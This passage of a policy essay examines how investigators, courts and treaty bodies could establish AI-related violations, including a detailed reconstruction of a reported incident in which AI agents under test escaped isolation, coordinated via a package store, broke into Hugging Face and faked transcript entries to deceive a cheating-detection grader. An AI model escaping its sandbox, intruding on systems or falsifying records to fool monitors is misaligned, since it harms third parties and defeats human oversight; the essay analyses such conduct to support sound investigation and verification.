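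Illinois's SB 315, which is separate from the liability bill mentioned earlier, requires audits. An audit is better evidence than a company's own statement if the auditor decides what to examine, because an auditor who sees only the files the company chose can confirm only that those files look fine. A good audit rule would give auditors access to any relevant record, require them to report directly to the state, and prevent a company from replacing them because it disliked the result.

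In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Embedded evaluators can see work that no official would know to ask about, but they cannot compel the company to disclose anything. Their access depends on an agreement that the company can narrow or end, and METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic showed how much a company may remove before publication. But a confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse anyone from a subpoena, so a prosecutor could make the evaluators testify about what they saw. Companies know this and might show evaluators less as a result.

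### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it is to establish facts inside an AI company. OpenAI was using a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym to test agents, some of which could run for many days. Each agent was supposed to be isolated, but many found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages they were allowed to use, and then found a way through it to the internet.

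According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server on 11 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack nine days later, on 20 July, which was four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

OpenAI had seen signs much earlier. By about 26 May an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to the report, the board's existence and importance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response.

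A prosecutor trying to prove recklessness would want the notes from 27 June, which should show what the on-call staff understood and whom they told. Those notes could also determine when a reporting period began. If OpenAI "discovered" an incident on 27 June, a 15-day period would have ended on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If it discovered one on 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August. Drafters should specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period.

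OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face by comparing records with the company. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files from an outside storage account the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. Because the two companies had different interests and kept separate records, the match is much stronger proof than either company's logs alone. Investigators should look for similar matches in the records of cloud providers, chip suppliers and electricity companies.

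OpenAI also invited three outsiders to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms in unusual detail. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions. They could not search OpenAI's systems or question the unreleased model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the text.

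OpenAI had planned one visit of two days. The reviewers made three, and what they could establish changed each time.

| Visit | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more; the full message board late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time | The transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity |
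| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Over 90% of the activity, and proof that agents had faked parts of the record |

OpenAI had picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which was a reasonable way to start, and nothing suggests that it was hiding the rest. But a review that ended on schedule would have rested on a minority of the evidence. The reviewers discovered that transcripts were missing by choosing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. In the final set of transcripts, they found the agent for 99 of the 100, so the share of messages by missing agents is probably below about 5%. Any investigator who has two records of the same events can use this method, and a court should ask for a similar check before it accepts that a company has handed over everything.

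About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The agents believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they found a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious fakes but could not rule out better ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs or runs, and only someone with the original files could check.

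Most transcripts also lacked the exact times of individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to check the clock. The estimates were usually accurate to within a minute, but one was off by about nine hours. An error of that size could reverse the apparent order of an alert and the act it should have prevented.

The reviewers had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access. Copies of this model had taken part in the attack. The reviewers found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had lied to them. A defence lawyer could use these problems to challenge the evidence. Investigators should use a different company's model where they can, and have people check a random sample of its findings.

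The agreed scope excluded several of the questions that matter most to a prosecutor: whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well the company responded, how the behaviour arose in training, and what happened before 26 June. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. He wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested making it compulsory after serious incidents.

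That seems right, but the comparison is limited because American law bars the use of the Board's reports in lawsuits for damages, partly so that people will speak freely. The Board can subpoena records, and legislators could create a similar body for AI while letting prosecutors collect the underlying logs separately.

### When a company's own reports prove the case

Officials need less access if the law makes companies measure and report their own conduct. Under the US Clean Water Act, for example, a factory with a permit to discharge waste into a river has to sample the water on a set schedule, keep the results for at least three years, and send them to the authorities. Someone has to sign each report, and anyone who knowingly makes a false one can face up to two years in prison.

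In Sierra Club v. Union Oil (1987), an environmental group sued over a refinery near San Francisco, using the refinery's own reports of discharges above the permitted limits. Union Oil said that some of the readings came from sampling errors, and the trial judge agreed. The federal appeals court disagreed, holding that a company cannot contradict its own reports in this way, because Congress wanted enforcement to be simple and accepting the excuse would reward careless sampling.

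An AI law could require a developer to report the compute used in each large run and the official test score of each saved copy. If a report gave a score of 28 networks and the limit was 25, the prosecutor would need little more than the report. But applying the rule in *Union Oil* strictly would be too harsh for capability tests, which go wrong more often than water samples. Another appeals court softened it in *United States v. Allegheny Ludlum* (2004) by letting a steel company argue that laboratory errors had made its reported pollution too high. A sensible version for AI would let a developer correct a score if it found a specific fault and reported it promptly, before anyone accused it of a violation.

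Self-reporting reveals violations more easily when companies are honest. It works for water pollution partly because inspectors can take their own samples from the river. For AI, inspectors would have to repeat some of the company's tests and compare its reported compute with electricity bills or, eventually, with readings from monitoring equipment on the chips.

### Who can refuse to hand over evidence

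The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them, but the Supreme Court held in Hale v. Henkel (1906) that companies do not have this right. In Braswell v. United States (1988), the Court held that a company's president and sole shareholder had to hand over its records even if they might incriminate him personally. Prosecutors may use the records against him, but may not tell the jury that he produced them.

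A chief executive who approved a forbidden training run cannot withhold the company's copy of a memo that warned her, but she can refuse to say whether she read it. Prosecutors can instead give a junior colleague immunity, which means that they cannot use his testimony, or anything they learn from it, against him. He then has to answer their questions. In the EU, by contrast, the highest court held in Orkem v Commission (1989), a competition case, that companies must supply facts and documents but need not admit a violation. The European Commission could probably ask how many chips a company used, but not make it admit that the run was illegal.

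Legal privilege protects confidential talks between a company and its lawyers, but not the facts they discussed, so an alert remains available as evidence even if a lawyer later wrote a memo about it. Privilege is harder to settle when lawyers run the investigation. OpenAI says that outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were "retained to assist counsel" after the Hugging Face attack. This common arrangement gives companies an argument for keeping the experts' working papers private, but the argument can fail. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. Drafters could avoid this dispute by requiring developers to file a factual incident report that no privilege covers.

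Companies can rarely justify withholding evidence because it contains trade secrets, since a judge can limit who sees the weights and require experts to examine them on the company's premises. Government secrecy is harder to overcome. If a developer does classified work for the military, the government's prosecutors may have to choose between revealing a secret and losing a case. Under a 1980 statute, an American judge can allow a summary in place of a secret document, but if the defence needs the original and the government won't release it, the judge can dismiss the charge. Companies could reduce the problem by keeping classified projects on separate systems from the start.

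### Making digital evidence hold up in court

Once investigators have the files, they must show that the files are what they appear to be. For model weights, the basic tool is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code from a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

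If testers record a hash of the model's weights when they run the official test, a prosecutor can later show that the file on the company's server is the same model that got into 31 networks. A developer can also send the regulator a hash of every saved copy without revealing the weights. A mismatch is weaker evidence that two models differ, because rounding the weights to save memory changes the hash but leaves the model almost the same. Experts would then have to compare the weights themselves.

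A log can use hashes to reveal tampering. The software calculates a code for each entry from that entry and the code before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 500, the codes for that entry and every later one change. The company could recalculate them all to hide the change, so it should send the latest code to an outsider every day, which would leave it less than a day to rewrite anything unnoticed. But such a log shows only that nobody changed an entry after the software wrote it. The faked commands in the Hugging Face transcripts were false from the start, so the log would have preserved them as they were. The logging software therefore has to run somewhere the model cannot reach.

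Investigators also need a chain of custody, a record of everyone who held the evidence and when. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had at times controlled the system that stored their own messages, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, 12 days after the agents started it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to edit or delete messages, but found no successful attempts. In American courts, the side offering the evidence needs only enough proof for a jury to find it genuine, and gaps in the chain mostly affect how much weight the jury gives it. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify a digital copy in writing, usually by matching hashes.

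A preservation order stops a company from deleting records while investigators work out what they need. It should name the weights, saved copies, logs, monitoring alerts and staff messages, and require the company to switch off automatic deletion. After an incident, the order may conflict with the need to make systems safe. On 20 July OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts and shut down programs that the agents had created, and the company then wiped compromised machines. It kept some of the files and later locked the model's weights in restricted storage. A statute should require a company to copy each machine before wiping it, unless waiting would be dangerous. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation already carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the main offence in S. 5493.

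If records are missing, a court may infer that they were damaging to the company. In American civil cases, a judge can tell the jury to assume this about lost digital files only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. Carelessness leads to milder remedies. This distinction makes sense because missing records are weaker evidence of guilt when innocent companies often lose records too. In the Hugging Face case, for example, most transcripts had small gaps, often because the software had restarted.

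Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a model is over the limit, and then learns that the training logs have disappeared. If 30% of guilty companies and 3% of innocent ones lose such logs, the chance of guilt rises to 87%. If 20% of innocent companies lose them, the chance of guilt rises only to 50%. A law requiring developers to keep a second copy elsewhere could cut that 20% to about 4%, if the two copies fail independently, and missing logs would then raise the chance of guilt to about 83%.

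## How could one state show that another had broken an agreement?

A judge can order an AI company to preserve its logs and penalise it if they disappear, but nobody has that power over the government of the United States or China. If either suspected the other of training a forbidden model, no prosecutor would take the case, and the records would be in a foreign country, perhaps on a military base.

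A state with evidence of a violation might have no court to take it to. China does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, and the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s. Because the court needs both sides' consent, neither could sue the other over an AI agreement unless the agreement allowed it. MIRI's draft agreement instead sends disputes to an Executive Council of governments, whose members might vote to please an ally. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but either country can veto them.

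The accuser also has to connect the violation to a government, because a state is not automatically responsible for everything companies on its territory do. In the version of MIRI's draft from If Anyone Builds It, each state promises not to conduct or permit forbidden training. A government that discovers a forbidden training run must stop and report it. The accuser would therefore try to show that the run took place and that the government knew or should have known about it.

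### What the International Court of Justice accepts as proof

In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In Corfu Channel (1949), the ICJ held that Albania's control of its waters alone did not prove that it knew about the mines and did not shift the burden of proof. But because such control can make direct proof impossible, the court let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided the facts pointed to a single conclusion and left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts who visited the coast found that Albanian lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

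The same reasoning would apply to a large secret data centre. Suppose satellite images show a new building with its own power station on a guarded military site, and shipping records show that 20,000 AI chips disappeared from a nearby port. The government could not plausibly deny knowing about the building. But the images would not show what the chips were computing, so the accuser would have a stronger case if it alleged an undeclared cluster, which MIRI's draft forbids whatever the chips are used for.

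*Corfu Channel* also involved unlawfully gathered evidence and state secrets. After the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission. The ICJ held that this violated Albanian sovereignty but still relied on the mines as evidence. Britain refused to produce some naval orders because they were secret, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal.

For the gravest accusations, the ICJ requires evidence that is "fully conclusive". It applied that standard in Bosnia v. Serbia (2007), where Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of the 1990s. The court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica and that Serbia had failed to prevent it, but did not find that Serbia had directed those forces. Serbia had supplied the minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, and the court declined to demand the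 full text. The court's vice-president dissented, partly because those passages might have shown how much control Serbia had over those forces.

Proving that a government was trying to build a machine that could destroy humanity would presumably also require "fully conclusive" evidence, but proving that it failed to declare 500 chips probably would not. Drafters should therefore make the smaller failures violations in their own right, and allow a tribunal to assume that any records a state withholds would have counted against it.

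### Evidence that governments will not show

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing one, but it did not publicly name the missile until late 2017 or explain its reasoning until a year later. It said Russia had flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then over shorter distances from a mobile one, to hide that the missile was banned. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. The United States left the treaty in 2019, and no neutral body decided who was right.

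The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had a similar difficulty with Iran. Much of its evidence about Iran's past weapons research came from foreign intelligence services, some of which would not let the agency give Iran copies. Iran said the material was forged. The agency checked the material against purchasing records, interviews and its own inspections, and concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated programme of weapons-related research before the end of 2003. In a dispute over AI, a finding that came 12 years later would be too late to be useful.

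MIRI's draft creates a division to receive intelligence from governments and protect its sources. As the IAEA did, the division could use a secret tip to decide where to look and then collect evidence that it can show to everyone. The draft also bars states from obstructing each other's "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other remote surveillance, and it counts "cyber" among these means. Under a literal reading, a company that expelled Chinese or American government hackers from its network might be obstructing verification. Hackers who can read training logs can probably also steal model weights. The draft requires states to respect international law when they gather information, but that law is unclear about spying.

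Individuals can also report violations. The draft protects employees, contractors, suppliers and their families, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and requires states to offer them asylum. These incentives can also attract liars. An Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany, code-named Curveball, falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories, and the United States cited his claim in its case for invading Iraq in 2003. Uncorroborated testimony should be enough to start an inspection, but not to prove a violation.

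### Do nuclear treaties depend on bright lines?

The main nuclear bans are vague, although people who want a numerical limit on AI often cite nuclear treaties as proof that clear limits work. Katalina Hernández gives the typical examples of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture" them, but the treaty does not define the word. In 1968 the American negotiator William Foster told the Senate that building a prototype would break the promise, but enriching uranium under inspection for a peaceful programme would not. For activities between those two, he said, facts showing that the purpose was to get a bomb would tend to show a violation. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids any "nuclear explosion" and does not define that term. The United States interprets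 it as banning even a tiny explosive chain reaction, and in 2019 an American intelligence chief said Russia was probably not keeping to that standard. The treaty's sensor network easily detected North Korea's tests, but it cannot reliably detect explosions that small.

The IAEA calls 8 and 25 kilograms "significant quantities". Its inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much material quickly, ideally within a month for separated plutonium. States may lawfully hold more than these amounts, and Japan has several tonnes of plutonium under inspection.

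Some agreements set clear limits, which work best when inspectors can directly measure what is limited. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. Iran exceeded the limit in July 2019, and the IAEA confirmed it the same day, so nobody had to argue about Iran's intent.

A 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons was much harder to verify. Seismologists could estimate the size of a test only to within about a factor of two, and for years the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. The rock under the Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, which made Soviet tests look bigger than they were. In 1988 a research office of the US Congress concluded that the estimates were consistent with Soviet compliance. Each country then measured an explosion at the other's site,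 and the treaty came into force in 1990.

A compute limit resembles the 150-kiloton limit more than the 300-kilogram one, because an inspector without honest records may also be wrong by a factor of two. The United States and China could copy the Soviet-American experiment before agreeing on a limit. Each could carry out a training run of known size while the other's experts tried to estimate it from outside. Both would then know how far an estimate had to exceed the limit before it was evidence of a violation.

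### How the IAEA turns measurements into a finding

For declared nuclear material, the IAEA starts with bookkeeping. Its inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 950. It should have 250 left, but inspectors measure 243, so 7 kilograms are unaccounted for. If the measurements have a standard error of 2 kilograms, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 4,000 years of honest operation. If the standard error is 10 kilograms, it would arise in about one year in four. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year with an error of 1% has a standard error of 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can reveal that somebody moved the material even when the measurements are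 too imprecise to show a loss.

When inspectors find a discrepancy, the IAEA asks the state to explain and may take samples. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the director general reports to the 35-state Board of Governors, which votes on whether to refer the case to the UN Security Council. Under the standard inspection agreement, the Board can act if the agency is unable to verify that no nuclear material was diverted, even without finding that any was. That rule would be valuable in an AI agreement because it prevents a state from blocking a case simply by keeping inspectors out.

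Bookkeeping doesn't help inspectors find material that a state never declared, as the Syrian case shows. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building. In April 2008 the United States gave the IAEA intelligence, including photographs from inside the original building, which suggested that it had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared.

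Syria said the uranium came from Israel's bombs. The inspectors thought that unlikely and asked to see three related sites, but Syria refused. In May 2011 the director general reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor. In June the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and refer the case to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action.

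The referral took more than three years, even though the accusers had photographs and the inspectors had physical samples. In 2025, after Syria's government had fallen, the IAEA reported that it had also found processed uranium at one of the related sites. The evidence against Syria was good, but the agency could not make other governments act on it.

### The chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that use. Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals because waterworks need it, but it becomes a chemical weapon when somebody puts it in a bomb. The lists determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check.

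An AI agreement could use a purpose test to cover methods that nobody had thought of when negotiators wrote the limits, but the test would be harder to apply. A state that stores tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient with no factory that uses it would need to explain why, but a state that trains a very large model can say that it wants to discover medicines, and the same model might do that and also help to build a superintelligence.

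The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site anywhere in another member's territory. No state has ever asked for one. An accuser risks revealing its sources, finding nothing and provoking a demand for an inspection in return. When Britain accused Russia of the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, it asked the convention's inspectorate to identify the poison in samples from Britain, but did not demand an inspection in Russia.

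MIRI relies on the same tool. The table compares its draft with the two treaties.

| Agreement | Who can stop an inspection | How quickly inspectors get access |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 31 of the 41 council members, voting within 12 hours | Within 108 hours of arriving in the country |
| Test-ban treaty (not yet in force) | Nobody has to; the inspection needs 30 votes out of 51 | Inspectors arrive within six days of the request |
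| MIRI's draft, 15-member version | Nobody has to; the inspection needs 8 votes out of 15 | Within 24 hours of the agency's call |

The chemical weapons rule is better for an accuser, because an inspection goes ahead unless there is overwhelming opposition. Under MIRI's rule, eight governments have to support an inspection, which would offend the accused state. The version by Scher and colleagues starts with a Council of only the United States and China. If that Council decided by majority vote, both members would have to agree, so each could block any inspection of itself.

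### What MIRI's draft does about a suspected violation

In the version from If Anyone Builds It, a state that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the accused state must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can go to the Executive Council, which can collect documents and hold closed technical sessions. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions".

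At the rate used earlier, 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in just under three days, so an accused state could finish a forbidden run before its explanation was due. Instead of waiting for the explanation, the accuser can request a challenge inspection immediately if it has "credible information". The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country unless the Council changes the number. It sets no standard of proof for the Council's own findings, and it does not stop an accused state that sits on the Council from voting.

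After the agency calls an inspection, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. That should stop people from driving away with thousands of chips within 24 hours. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy elsewhere in about 13 minutes. The accused state should therefore have to cut the site's outside connections and stop anyone from wiping its machines as soon as the inspection is called. The accused state must also approve the individual inspectors. To prevent delay, the draft has the agency keep lists of approved inspectors, but a hostile government could refuse to approve anyone who knows enough about AI.

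Protective actions include seizing chips, sabotage and military force. Any member may take them if it has "credible evidence" that somebody is working towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The member does not need the Council's permission, although the Council reviews the action afterwards. The member must publish a statement of its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but the draft does not require it to publish its evidence.

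MIRI's drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law, and this article has the most serious legal problems. They base it on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend that right to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an attack in the ordinary sense. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The draft would also permit strikes on countries that never joined, and a treaty cannot take away the rights of states that have not agreed to it.

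A state that used force would have to prove its case if the dispute reached the ICJ. In Oil Platforms (2003), the United States defended its attacks on Iranian platforms by arguing that Iran had hit one ship with a missile and another with a mine. The court put the burden of proof on the United States, found its satellite pictures too unclear and called its evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The "credible evidence" standard in MIRI's draft is probably much lower than the one the court applied.

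MIRI would reply that waiting for conclusive proof is reckless because a single superintelligence could kill everyone. That is reasonable for anyone who shares its estimate of the danger, but bombing a nuclear-armed state on a mistaken suspicion could also cause a catastrophe. A strike destroys evidence too, as happened in Syria, where inspectors first reached the site nine months after the bombing. At a minimum, a state that takes protective action should have to give the agency its evidence beforehand or, in an emergency, within hours of acting.

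Inspections are of little use against a state that breaks the agreement openly. Scher and colleagues accept this and would rely on export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, disruption. A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must give up or disable its large chip clusters. A government leaving to build a superintelligence would be unlikely to cooperate.

### Why hidden research is harder to find than hidden material

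Uranium and chips are physical, so inspectors can count them and check whether any are missing. A better training method may be a few pages of mathematics that one person can memorize and take out of the building. Inspectors can't detect this by counting, because the original is still there.

MIRI wants inspectors to keep track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research. The draft treaty's notes also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who thought there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of compute to develop a leading model. The agency could interview and monitor people with these skills, and place auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from forbidden research.

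The history of biological weapons shows how hard a violation can be to detect. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989. AI researchers have so far changed jobs and talked about their work far more freely than Soviet bioweapons scientists did. A secret AI project of that size would therefore be harder to hide in California, though perhaps not in a closed military town.

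Secret research may also show up in what a model can do. Suppose a country declares a model trained with 10²³ operations, but tests show that it can do what normally takes 10²⁴. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the model is about two years ahead of the trend. MIRI's draft lets the agency test declared models to decide whether its limits need changing, and the same tests could reveal such a jump. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as better data or training on the answers of a larger model. The result would justify asking to see the training code, and a refusal would be easier to prove than the secret research.

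### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

The United States and China are not negotiating anything like MIRI's agreement. According to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, they held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements that followed, in which both governments promised further talks on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The American text uses Trump's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has AI, but this difference doesn't matter for a promise to talk.

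Neither text restricts what either country may develop, so there is nothing to verify yet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

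Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. He points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and Washington could not have warned anybody before hearing from OpenAI. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the two sides should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that does not report.

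With those rules, the channel could produce evidence. If an American agent shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, a warning from Washington within a day would suggest that the attack was an accident. If records later showed that American officials had known for two weeks and said nothing, China would have good reason to suspect that it was not an accident.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Outsiders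 would find it extremely hard to check whether an officer had made a decision or had just approved what a machine recommended.

The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether the round took place or what it produced. Bessent had said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a useful start, because two countries that test models differently could not agree on whether one had crossed a capability threshold.

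Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. A narrower agreement may be more realistic. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. A first AI agreement could similarly cover only what each side can already see for itself, such as the construction of very large data centres.
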